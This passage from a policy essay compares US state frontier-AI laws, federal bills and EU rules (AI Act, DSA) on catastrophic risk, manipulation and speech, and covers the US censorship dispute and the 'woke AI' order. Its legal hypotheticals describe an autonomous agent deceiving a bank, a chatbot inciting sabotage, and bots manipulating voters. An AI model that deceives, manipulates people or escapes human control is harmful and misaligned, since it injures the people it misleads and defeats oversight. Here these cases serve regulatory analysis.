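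The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the 2025 article with a new one. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" opens with the same words as California's, and a separate section deals with loss of equity. New York's Department of Financial Services can now write detailed rules, but an agency can't normally extend a statute about mass casualties to cover elections.

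Illinois followed in July 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), or on 6 July according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text as the chamber had amended it) repeats California's definition almost word for word, along with the exclusions and the rule on share prices. Illinois is stricter on enforcement, requiring yearly independent audits from 2028 and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days.

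According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws amount to a national standard in practice because developers will release their models in all three states and everywhere else. If so, California's list of harms now effectively defines which harms frontier developers must consider across the US.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

Some proposals in Congress cover a wider range of harms. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the largest models to put them through a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The programme would collect evidence on "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure, as well as significant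 erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, so it is closer to the EU's concept of systemic risk than to anything in state law. An AI campaign that frightened people away from polling stations could plausibly count as eroding civil liberties. A campaign that won votes with false stories fits less easily, because deceiving voters does not take away their rights.

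Hawley also joined the Democrat Dick Durbin in sponsoring the AI LEAD Act, which would let people harmed by AI systems sue under product liability rules. The bill counts psychological injury and, in serious cases, the distortion of a person's behaviour as harm. This comes close to the Code's language on manipulation, but the bill would compensate particular victims after the event, without requiring developers to assess in advance what their models could do to an electorate.

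The larger question in Congress has been *pre-emption*, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions the order as background to New York's decision. A president can't repeal a state law, but he can send government lawyers to challenge it in court and ask Congress to override it.

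The members of Congress elected on 3 November 2026 take their seats in January 2027, when any bill still pending from the old Congress lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Unless Congress passes a pre-emption statute or a court blocks the state laws, California's stays in force and the Illinois and New York laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The state laws already allow for federal action. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it included independent audits.

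Congress could also copy SB 53. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* argued against this because enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. A federal copy would presumably keep SB 53's list of harms. The pre-emption clause would then determine what happened to rules on manipulation. State laws on deepfakes and chatbots would survive a clause limited to catastrophic risk, but not one covering all state AI regulation.

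### What the drafters said about speech

Commentators tend to explain the narrow scope by the First Amendment. The drafters' published reasons are different.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) advised legislators to concentrate on *marginal risk*, the danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says SB 53 tries to do this. A search engine can lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can guide them through making a new one. In the committee's view, every kind of incident the bill lists used to require expert knowledge.

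Marginal risk explains why bioweapons are on the list better than it explains why manipulation is not. The same analysis cites studies in which chatbots persuaded people better than humans did, particularly when they had personal information. It also describes a secret experiment on Reddit in which bots posed as real people and tried to change users' minds. One bot claimed to be a Black man and criticised the Black Lives Matter movement. The committee warned that such methods, used at scale, "could undermine democratic institutions". A search engine could not have done what those bots did, yet the definition leaves out manipulation without explanation.

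The committee's analysis never mentions the First Amendment. Wiener's statement in it is about innovation and responsible practice, and the findings at the start of SB 53 list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Newsom objected in his veto message that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting and lacked an empirical basis, and Hochul's complaint was about specificity. In a joint letter that the committee reprinted in part, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for changes to SB 53, objecting to the revenue threshold, the risk to trade secrets, the whistleblower rules and the penalties.

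The lack of First Amendment discussion in the legislative record is weak evidence about why legislators left manipulation out of these bills. Legislators have good reason to keep constitutional doubts out of the record, since an opponent could quote them in court, and a bill about nerve agents gives them little occasion to discuss political speech. But it is still an inference that First Amendment concerns explain the omission.

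In a LessWrong discussion of *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentator imagined Newsom calling the attorney general to demand that he shut down Grok, xAI's chatbot, because of its political posts. The attorney general replies that the bill deals only with catastrophic harm, "not mean posts on X". The commentator thought a court might hear an argument that the posts had caused $500 million in damage, but would probably reject it. SB 1047's catch-all made its coverage of such cases slightly uncertain, but SB 53 has no catch-all.

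### The case for the narrow scope

The strongest argument for the American definition is that people who disagree about politics can still agree on whether a harm meets it. Coroners can count deaths and insurers can estimate the cost of a destroyed substation, but nobody can count the votes a chatbot changed, because voters are also influenced by relatives, newspapers and the candidates.

Numerical thresholds help less than they seem to, though, because SB 53 is mostly about forecasts. A company has to estimate the chance that its model will contribute to 50 deaths, and a forecast about a pandemic is no easier to check than one about an election. But everyone knows what the company is trying to forecast and will know if the disaster happens, whereas the parties in a close election may dispute for years whether there was any manipulation.

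Under California's SB 53, only the state attorney general, an elected politician, can sue, and one of the grounds is that a company failed to follow its own safety framework. If frameworks had to cover election manipulation, he could sue a company for doing too little about messages that had helped the other party. To prove his case, he would have to show a judge which messages the company should have stopped, which would immediately draw a First Amendment challenge. A federal court had already struck down a California law on election deepfakes in August 2025. Under SB 53 as it stands, he only has to ask whether the company carried out the weapons tests it promised.

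Companies could challenge even the narrow law as compelled speech, because it requires them to publish reports. But a requirement to publish factual reports about safety tests is much less open to challenge than rules about political messages.

The narrow bills have also attracted votes from both parties. SB 53 passed the California Senate 37 to 0 before Wiener added the transparency rules in July 2025, and the privacy committee then approved it 10 to 0. The legislative tracker LegiScan labels the Illinois measure a "Broadly Bipartisan Bill" on its page *IL SB0315*, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes it without complaint as a law on safety, transparency and accountability. A duty to reduce disinformation would probably not get the same reception, since many Republicans regard such duties as censorship.

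Supporters of a broader law can answer that bipartisan support shows only that a bill is easy to pass. Legislators can agree on preventing nerve agent attacks, for example, because nobody is in favor of them.

### What the scope leaves out

The most obvious objection is that the committee's own list of dangers includes deepfakes used to influence elections, bias, invasions of privacy and powerful people who use AI to "suppress dissent, spread propaganda and disinformation", none of which SB 53 addresses. The threshold also excludes harms that build up slowly. If 80 depressed users killed themselves over a year after a popular chatbot encouraged them to, the deaths would exceed 50 but would hardly be one incident.

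Defenders reply that other laws address these problems. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* observes that most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in aiming at catastrophe. ZwillGen (2025) adds that states are considering bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California passed more than a dozen AI laws in the same season as SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). SB 53 also states that its duties add to those under other laws, so complying with it doesn't excuse a company from them.

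This is a good reply for discrimination and unsafe chatbots, because legislators can write rules for the lender that uses a scoring tool or the company that sells a companion app. It is much weaker for mass political influence. Fraud law punishes the fraudster, and a deepfake law usually punishes whoever publishes the clip. Neither requires the model's developer to find out beforehand how persuasive the model is.

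The drafters of the EU's Code gave the same reply when they moved privacy and discrimination off the compulsory list, and CDT found gaps in each of the laws they named. But Americans may see the remaining gap differently. Many would say the state should leave political persuasion alone, even when it is misleading and done by a machine, so they would not consider its omission from a law a flaw.

### Four incidents under both sets of rules

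How much the difference matters depends on the case. In the four examples below, a law "reaches" an incident if it required the developer to look for that kind of risk in advance and deal with it. Neither system makes a developer liable merely because harm occurred. The examples assume a developer that has signed the EU's Code and is large enough for all the duties to apply.

In a hypothetical election, a foreign contractor uses a model to run 5,000 fake personas on social media for two months. The personas befriend voters, learn what worries them and send each one a different story. The contractor's candidate wins by 900 votes, and nobody is physically hurt.

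SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois do not cover a contractor who uses a model to deceive voters and swing an election. The scheme causes no deaths or property loss, so the model's role in it does not matter. SB 1047 would probably not have covered it either, unless a court had accepted a stolen election as a threat to public security comparable to a mass-casualty attack. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill might cover it if the contractor worked for a foreign adversary, because the adversary would then have used the model as a weapon. The Code clearly covers it, because deceiving a large population to change its vote is harmful manipulation. A developer that had assessed the risk properly may still have complied with the Code, even though its model helped to swing the election.

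*A fraud.* An autonomous agent with no one supervising it imitates a chief financial officer's voice and persuades a bank to transfer $1.2 billion.

SB 53 covers this case because the agent obtained property by false pretense, without meaningful human oversight, and the loss exceeds $1 billion. The American laws therefore cover some harm that a model does purely by lying, if it lies to obtain money rather than to win votes. But small changes to the facts would alter the result. If a gang directs the agent every day, the condition about human oversight is not met. If the agent takes $5,000 from each of 250,000 pensioners over six months, the total is $1.25 billion, but a court may not regard it as a single incident. The July draft's phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" would have settled that point.

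Fraud is not one of the four risks the EU rules specify. An agent acting against its developer's instructions would come under loss of control, and the deception of 250,000 pensioners could be harmful manipulation of a large population. A bank official who approves billion-dollar transfers might count as a high-stakes decision-maker, though the Code doesn't settle this. Even if none of these categories applied, the developer would have to consider whether its model posed a wider risk to public security or society. The EU rules are therefore more likely than California's to cover the fraud against the pensioners.

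A model repeats a published textbook's instructions for making a chemical weapon. A user follows them, and 60 people die.

California's law excludes this case because the information was publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. Illinois has the same exclusion. The argument would change if the model had done more than repeat the textbook, for example by correcting the user's mistakes over several weeks. That is closer to expert-level assistance, which a textbook can't give because it doesn't answer questions. Under SB 1047, lawyers would have had to argue over whether an ordinary person could reasonably have found the textbook.

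The Code has no equivalent exclusion. But its definition of weapons risk focuses on models that make an attack significantly easier or more destructive, and repeating a recipe available in any university library does neither. A developer could record the risk, compare it with what the textbook already offers and accept it. Neither system would probably require much more here, although in Europe the developer would have to show its reasoning to the AI Office.

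In a hypothetical case, a companion chatbot convinces a group of users that a local power station is poisoning their children. They set fire to the station, and 60 people die in the blackout that follows.

This is the hardest case for the American laws. Enough people died in a single incident, but the laws also require the model to have done something on their list. The chatbot didn't help with any of the listed kinds of weapon or launch a cyberattack. Arson and sabotage aren't listed, but murder is, and under California law a person who advises and encourages a murder can be as guilty as the killer. If the deaths amounted to murder, a prosecutor could argue that a human who had said what the chatbot said would be guilty of it. A court would have to accept that argument and also find that the chatbot had acted without meaningful human oversight. The clause on evading control applies only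 if the chatbot had escaped the control of its developer or user, and a companion chatbot that behaves as its training led it to may not have done so.

SB 1047 would have covered the case more clearly, because it extended generally to conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, and soliciting sabotage is a crime.

The EU rules cover this case more directly. The risks a signatory must consider include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure and radicalising content. Whether the case also counts as harmful manipulation depends on how many people are affected. A dozen users are not a large population, but if the chatbot has two million users and tells many of them similar stories, the developer has a harmful manipulation problem even if no user ever damages a power station.

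## The US government's censorship charge against EU digital rules

American states left political persuasion out of their frontier AI laws. The Trump administration has gone further, accusing the EU of using its digital rules to censor speech, including Americans' speech. Its officials have directed nearly all their accusations at the DSA, the EU's law on online platforms, rather than the AI Act. The accusations are still relevant to the AI Act because both laws require companies to address "systemic risks" that include harm to elections and public debate.

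### What the DSA requires of large platforms

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and again before they launch a feature that could change those risks greatly. The risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression;
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
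- gender-based violence and harm to public health, children and people's wellbeing.

Under Article 35, platforms must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against these risks, such as changing a recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees) or labelling deepfakes. Outside auditors check compliance every year, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

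Much of this concerns unlawful material or product design, but the group on elections also covers lawful speech. Suppose a false story about a candidate's health spreads quickly in the week before a vote. Publishing it may be legal, and the DSA does not order the platform to delete it. But the platform has to consider how its recommender system treats such stories, and the Commission can open a case if it thinks the platform did too little. Supporters see this as a rule about amplification, but critics argue that because the Commission can fine companies over lawful posts, companies will delete them to be safe. The DSA offers some protection against this, since platforms must respect freedom of expression when they enforce their terms, and users can appeal against removals.

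### Vance's speeches and the first House report

Vice President JD Vance made the charge at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. His complaint about speech concerned the DSA. CBS News reported that he objected to its "massive regulations" and to "policing so-called misinformation". The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration presses AI agenda at odds with Europe's* names the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, as his other target, while *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) also lists the AI Act.

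Three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, Vance widened the charge without naming any EU digital law. According to the transcript in Rev's *Vance Speaks at Munich Security Conference*, he accused "EU commissars" of threatening to shut down social media during civil unrest and called misinformation and disinformation "ugly Soviet era words". He also cited a Swedish conviction over Quran burnings, German police raids over anti-feminist posts, and a British man's conviction for praying silently near an abortion clinic. National authorities brought all these cases under national laws, and Britain is not in the EU. Valori's *Chi sostiene l’odio online in Europa e attacca il Digital Services Act* points out that the British case has nothing to do with the DSA, although campaigners often present the two together.

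Of Vance's examples, Romania comes closest to manipulation. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, after intelligence files described a disinformation campaign on TikTok in favour of the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. Vance called the evidence flimsy. He said it was wrong for Russia to buy advertisements to influence European elections, but that if a few hundred thousand dollars of advertising can destroy a democracy, "it wasn't very strong to begin with". On this view, even real foreign manipulation would not justify such rules, because voters can cope with it and governments will abuse the rules.

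Oana-Silvia Țoiu, Romania's foreign minister until October 2026, takes the opposite view. "Freedom of speech doesn't apply to Russian bots," she said, according to the Hindustan Times' *European Leaders See New Dangers in U.S.-Owned Social-Media Companies*. The Romanian files describe some 25,000 TikTok accounts, created two weeks before the vote and probably funded by Russia. Her argument works for the fake accounts, but it doesn't settle what a platform should do about posts by real Romanians who liked the content and shared it.

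To find documentary evidence for the charge, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed nine technology companies. On 25 July 2025 its staff published *The Foreign Censorship Threat*, an attack on the DSA. One of their main examples was a May 2025 Commission workshop in which, by the staff's account, a practice scenario treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The committee's Democrats responded with *Debunking Republicans' Misleading Report on the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)*, in which they argued that the DSA makes companies remove illegal content much as American law does with child sexual abuse material and pirated works. That comparison is fair for the DSA's rules on illegal content, but Articles 34 and 35 have no close American equivalent.

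### The cable and the visa bans

On 4 August 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable telling American diplomats in Europe to build opposition to the DSA. He objected to "undue" restrictions on expression in the EU's efforts against hateful speech, misinformation and disinformation, and to the costs for American companies, according to Reuters' *Rubio orders US diplomats to launch lobbying blitz against Europe's tech law* (2025). The State Department has also called the law "Orwellian", according to Tech Policy Press' *How US officials are pressuring Europe over its platform regulations*. A week before the cable, Washington and Brussels had agreed on the framework of a trade deal, but it did not include the DSA, according to PYMNTS's *State Department Orders Diplomats to Press for Changes to DSA* (2025). The administration was now using its embassies to pursue what it had not obtained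 in the trade talks.

In May 2025 the State Department announced that it would refuse visas to foreigners who censored Americans. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS announces new visa restriction policy for foreign nationals who censor Americans* quotes the policy, which covers officials who "demand that American tech platforms adopt global content moderation policies". On 23 December 2025 the department barred five Europeans. Fortune's *US denies visas for five Europeans alleging American censorship* (2025) names them as Thierry Breton, the former commissioner and public face of the DSA; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid.

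Rubio said the five had pressed American platforms to "censor, demonetize, and suppress" opinions they disliked, Fortune reported. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary for public diplomacy, said the bans reinforced a "red line" against censorship of Americans from abroad, according to TRT World's *US imposes visa bans on five individuals accused of censoring ‘American viewpoints’* (2025). The DSA was the main target, but only Breton had ever held power under it. HateAid has a formal role as a "trusted flagger", so platforms must handle its reports of illegal content first. The other two groups publish research and lobby platforms and advertisers, work that doesn't depend on EU law.

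The State Department did not have to prove that anyone had censored anything to impose the bans, because it relied on a section of immigration law that lets it exclude people whose entry could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *Department of State imposes visa sanctions on individuals for alleged online censorship*). It accepted that the conduct "may have been legal, and even socially acceptable" where the five lived (Mitchell, 2025, *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US*). Breton called the ban a "witch hunt" (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*), and Paris and Berlin condemned it as intimidation (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe*). Four of the five had only published, complained and lobbied, so punishing them is hard to reconcile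 with defending free speech.

### Reports, tariffs and a lawsuit in 2026

The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report released on 3 February 2026, drew on documents from ten companies and also attacked the voluntary codes that came before the DSA. The staff counted more than 100 closed-door meetings since 2020 in which, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), the Commission pressed platforms to change their moderation rules worldwide. In the notice for a hearing the next day, the House Judiciary Committee's *Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation* (2026), the committee named the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act as threats to speech. It also named the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large platforms, and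 two directives on corporate sustainability.

Over the following months, American officials acted against several European policies, and many of these had little to do with speech:

- In February the administration told diplomats to oppose data-sovereignty rules, which govern where companies store data. The week before, it had emerged that the US was planning a web portal to help Europeans see material that their governments block, according to Reuters' *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026).
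- In June President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.
- On 24 July he threatened an investigation under Section 301, the American trade law against unfair foreign practices. The Commission had just fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers, as the conservative site RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026) recounts.
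- On 24 September the Justice Department asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X, Elon Musk's social network, against a DSA fine.

The US took a softer measure through the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. In July American diplomats circulated a draft declaration on free speech that they hoped governments would sign at the UN in September. Rogers denied that it was meant to override the DSA, according to Mandiner's *Trumpéknak elege lett* (2026). In November Valori described a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying and strongly opposes the administration on this issue. According to the study, Washington planned to give $25 million to groups fighting alleged censorship in Europe.

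None of these measures targeted the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Few official American statements name those duties or the Code of Practice. The clearest example came in April 2025, when Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several governments to argue against the draft Code. AP's report on the start of enforcement, *EU to Crack Down on AI Deepfakes, Illicit Imagery and Hacking* (2026), mentions only antitrust fines as a source of Trump's irritation.

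American critics of the AI Act tend to focus on its economic costs. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for a Washington think tank, warns that compliance could deter investment and help China. Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, replied in September that the US was arriving at the same protections through its courts and state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*. She had a point about weapons and cyberattacks, but the state frontier laws omit manipulation.

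### The letter, the fine and the Grok case

Supporters of the censorship charge often cite a letter that Breton published on 12 August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. Breton reminded Musk of his duties under the DSA and warned that harmful content around events with a worldwide audience could spill over into the EU. The next day a Commission spokesperson said that Breton had not agreed the timing or wording with the Commission's president or his fellow commissioners. Breton resigned in September, and the Commission took no action against X over the interview.

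The letter supports part of the charge. A European official used a platform law to warn a platform's American owner about a conversation with an American candidate before it took place. Since his colleagues disowned the letter, it is weak evidence of a settled policy. But a platform's lawyers can't easily tell whether a commissioner is acting on his own or starting a case, and they may advise caution either way.

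The fine on X is much weaker support. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. Vance had said beforehand that the EU was punishing X "for not engaging in censorship", according to International Business Times' *US Justice Department Formally Joins Musk's Legal Fight*, and Trump also called the fine censorship. The Commission gave three grounds:

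- X sold blue checkmarks that suggested it had verified who an account belonged to, when it hadn't;
- it was not open enough about the advertising on its platform;
- it kept researchers from public data.

A company could fix all three without deleting a post. Researchers might use the data to find posts they want removed, but that would be a later dispute about those posts. X has relabelled the checkmarks, and in July 2026 the Commission accepted its plan to remedy the rest, according to Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine*.

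The Justice Department did not lead with censorship either when it announced its application to the court. Brett Shumate, a department official, said the Commission had tried to extend its authority to "American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction". X bases its own appeal on due process. The court must first decide whether the US has enough of a legal interest to take part.

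The fines also fit badly with the claim that the DSA singles out Americans. By December 2026 the Commission had fined three companies under it, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. Two were the Chinese retailers Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million), which together account for about 86% of the total. The complaint fits the DMA better, since Apple, Meta and Google have all paid large fines under that law, but the DMA regulates competition, not speech.

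The Commission's investigation of Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X, concerns a different kind of content. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, counts at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that spread on the platform. The Commission opened its case in January 2026 to find out whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and the case was still open in December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

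No American official defends such images, which are also illegal in the US, so this case doesn't support the charge either. But Vergnolle sees the case as a test of whether the DSA can deal with "more contested risks", such as disinformation. Someone who fears censorship would also expect the DSA to be applied to those risks next, but would want it to fail. So far the Commission has fined nobody over elections or disinformation. Its case against TikTok over the Romanian vote has been open since December 2024. According to Dumitrescu's *TikTok risks fine worth 6% of global turnover*, a Commission spokesman insisted that the Commission had no interest in who won, only in whether the result reflected the citizens' choice.

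Regulators can influence companies in meetings as well as through fines. The most useful evidence for the American charge is in the documents that the House committee obtained. Ji, in *Congress Subpoenaed the Censors. The Documents Confirm the Machine*, quotes a Google employee's email on whether to join a new Commission subgroup: "we don't really have a choice". He also describes a Commission handbook on "borderline content" that advised platforms on lawful material, including populist rhetoric, political satire and memes. Ji discloses a personal stake, since one of the groups on the visa list had named him as a source of disinformation. But the documents are public, and the email weakens the claim that the EU's codes were purely voluntary.

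The Commission made its code on disinformation less voluntary in 2025 by bringing it into the DSA's framework as a benchmark for compliance. The AI Act's Code of Practice works similarly, since a company may refuse it but must then satisfy the same regulator by other means.

Kaye (2026), a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* that "there is no censorship." He is right that the fines and open cases show no campaign against American opinions. But his denial is too sweeping as a description of everything the Commission has said to platforms in private.

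American pressure may also be affecting EU enforcement. EU officials told the Financial Times that tariff threats had influenced how the Commission handled cases against American companies over the previous 18 months, according to Mediafax's *UE vrea să restricționeze accesul copiilor la rețelele sociale*. The Commission's top competition official denied that such pressure had stopped it from opening investigations.

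### Europe's reply, and how its rules reach Americans

After the visa bans, France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave the usual European answer that Europe had adopted the DSA democratically and that the law had no reach outside Europe. The Commission also says its laws target no nationality, according to Lee's *US government seeks to join Elon Musk in challenge against EU’s fine*.

The first half of Barrot's answer is true. The European Parliament approved the DSA in July 2022 by 539 votes to 54, and the member states' governments agreed to it. This answers the claim by some Americans that unelected commissars made the law. It is a weaker reply to the charge of censorship, because an elected majority can vote for censorship, which is why the First Amendment limits what majorities in the US may do.

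His claim about reach is harder to judge, because it could mean that EU rules bind companies based elsewhere or that they dictate what people outside Europe see. The first is true, and Nagrath notes that the AI Act applies to any provider whose models reach users in the EU, wherever the company is. But neither law tells a company what to show people outside Europe, and the duty in Article 55 of the AI Act concerns risks at EU level. At least one ruling qualifies this. In 2019 the Court of Justice held, in a case about insults on Facebook, that an older EU law did not stop national courts from ordering the removal of an illegal post worldwide, within the limits of international law.

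Americans can feel the effects of European rules without any such order. Lorcán Price, counsel for the conservative legal group ADF International, told the House committee that the Commission was building a system of "worldwide narrative control" (Price 2026, written testimony in *Can't Run; Can't Hide*). A less dramatic explanation is that platforms find it cheaper to write one set of moderation rules than one for each continent, so a rule adopted to satisfy EU regulators may also apply in Texas. This is difficult to prove in a given case because platforms had other reasons to tighten their rules. Vance himself said in Munich that the Biden administration had "threatened and bullied" them into doing so.

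AI models make the effect more likely because a developer spends heavily to train one model and then serves it worldwide. It can limit some safeguards to Europe, for instance by filtering the answers European users receive or giving the model different standing instructions there. But if it trains the model to refuse a request, the model will refuse everywhere unless the developer does the extra training and testing for a separate European version. Companies can also release a model later in Europe, or without some features, so European duties don't always set the world's standard.

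Suppose a developer, worried about its next report to the AI Office, trains its model to decline requests for campaign messages aimed at particular groups of voters. A speechwriter in Ohio can then no longer use it to write a campaign message to dairy farmers. She can't sue the company under the First Amendment, which doesn't bind private firms, and the company could even argue that the Constitution protects its choice of model outputs. She can't easily sue the Commission either, because the First Amendment doesn't bind it and American courts generally grant foreign public bodies immunity.

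If a federal agency had pushed the company into the same decision, she would have a better case. In 2024 the Supreme Court allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York official who had allegedly pressed insurers to drop it. She would still have to show that the pressure caused the refusal. In another case that year, the Court turned away social media users who couldn't trace the removal of their posts to federal officials. An American court can decline to enforce a European order that someone brings before it, but if the company complies voluntarily, the court has no order to reject.

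This helps to explain why the administration has turned to visas, tariffs and diplomacy. It has also tried consumer law. In August 2025 Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson warned large technology companies that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws such as the DSA could count as an unfair or deceptive practice. The warning applies most strongly to a company that promises users free expression but quietly restricts it, since a developer that publishes its refusal policy has not deceived anyone.

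### When a model sits inside a platform

The AI Act and the DSA overlap when a company builds a general-purpose model into a very large platform or search engine, as X did with Grok. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the DSA's risk-management rules then cover the model as part of the platform. The company is presumed to have met the corresponding AI Act duties unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover. This is meant to spare companies from assessing the same risk twice.

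The overlap is large for election risks because Article 34 of the DSA already covers civic discourse and elections. A platform that has examined how its chatbot answers questions about candidates could argue that it has done the corresponding work under the AI Act. But the presumption appears in a recital and covers only the model as part of the platform. A developer that also sells the model to other businesses still has to consider what they might do with it. The presumption also makes little sense if the platform never did the DSA assessment. Vergnolle argues that Grok is part of X's service or a closely related system, and that X should have assessed it. If a company could leave its chatbot out of its DSA reports and then rely on the DSA to satisfy the AI Act, nobody would have checked the chatbot for manipulation under either law.

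Other platforms seem to have accepted that their assessments must cover AI. In 2025 most companies still described it as an emerging threat, but by 2026 they discussed generative AI in their assessments of all kinds of harm, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Google, for example, added the risk that users form unhealthy relationships with chatbots.

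The Commission's case against Meta over scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures, shows what it expects of risk assessments. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, the Commission objected in its preliminary findings of December 2026 that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or severe the harm was, and that the risk had barely changed over four annual reports. A case over political manipulation would probably raise the same questions, and people also disagree about what counts as a political scam.

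### The order against "woke AI"

The Trump administration also has views on what AI models should say. In Paris, Vance promised that American AI would be free from "ideological bias" and accused governments, businesses and non-profits of using AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks AI Summit* (2025). On 23 July 2025, two days before the first House report on the DSA, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

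The order sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. Models should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they should be ideologically neutral. Developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma to avoid, and mentions an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and of America's founders. Contracts must include both principles, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay to replace its system.

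The administration defends this as a customer's choice. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. A company that dislikes the terms can turn down the contract and still sell the same model to everyone else, whereas a company that rejects the AI Act's duties can't lawfully offer its model in the EU. Vendors can also comply with the order largely by disclosing documents such as the model's system prompt.

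The defence answers the charge that the order is a general speech rule, but it doesn't make the order neutral about content. To decide whether an answer about affirmative action contains a partisan judgement, an official must read it and compare it with some idea of a neutral answer. The AI Office will face the same difficulty if it ever has to decide whether a model distorts voters' beliefs. The order also overlaps with the Code, because a model could manipulate users through a slant they can't see.

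The order may also affect users in Europe. A developer that wants federal contracts could give agencies a special version of its model, or it could change the one model it serves to everybody. If it changed the shared model, a teacher in Lyon who asked about the history of immigration would get an answer shaped partly by the US government's wishes. She would have no more recourse in a French court than the speechwriter in Ohio has in an American one.

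## Whether the AI Act's broad duties lead developers to suppress lawful speech

Jacob Mchangama and Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, make the most detailed argument that the AI Act itself will suppress lawful speech. They also object to Trump's order on "woke AI". Their *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"* (2025) compares a Dutch regulator with the White House, because officials in both places complained that AI was not producing the political content they wanted.

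Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) view the EU more favorably than the US administration does. They ranked six jurisdictions by how well their rules on generative AI protect expression, and placed the EU a close second to the US. They are concerned about the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, which Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt want legislators to narrow or remove.

### From vague words to refused requests

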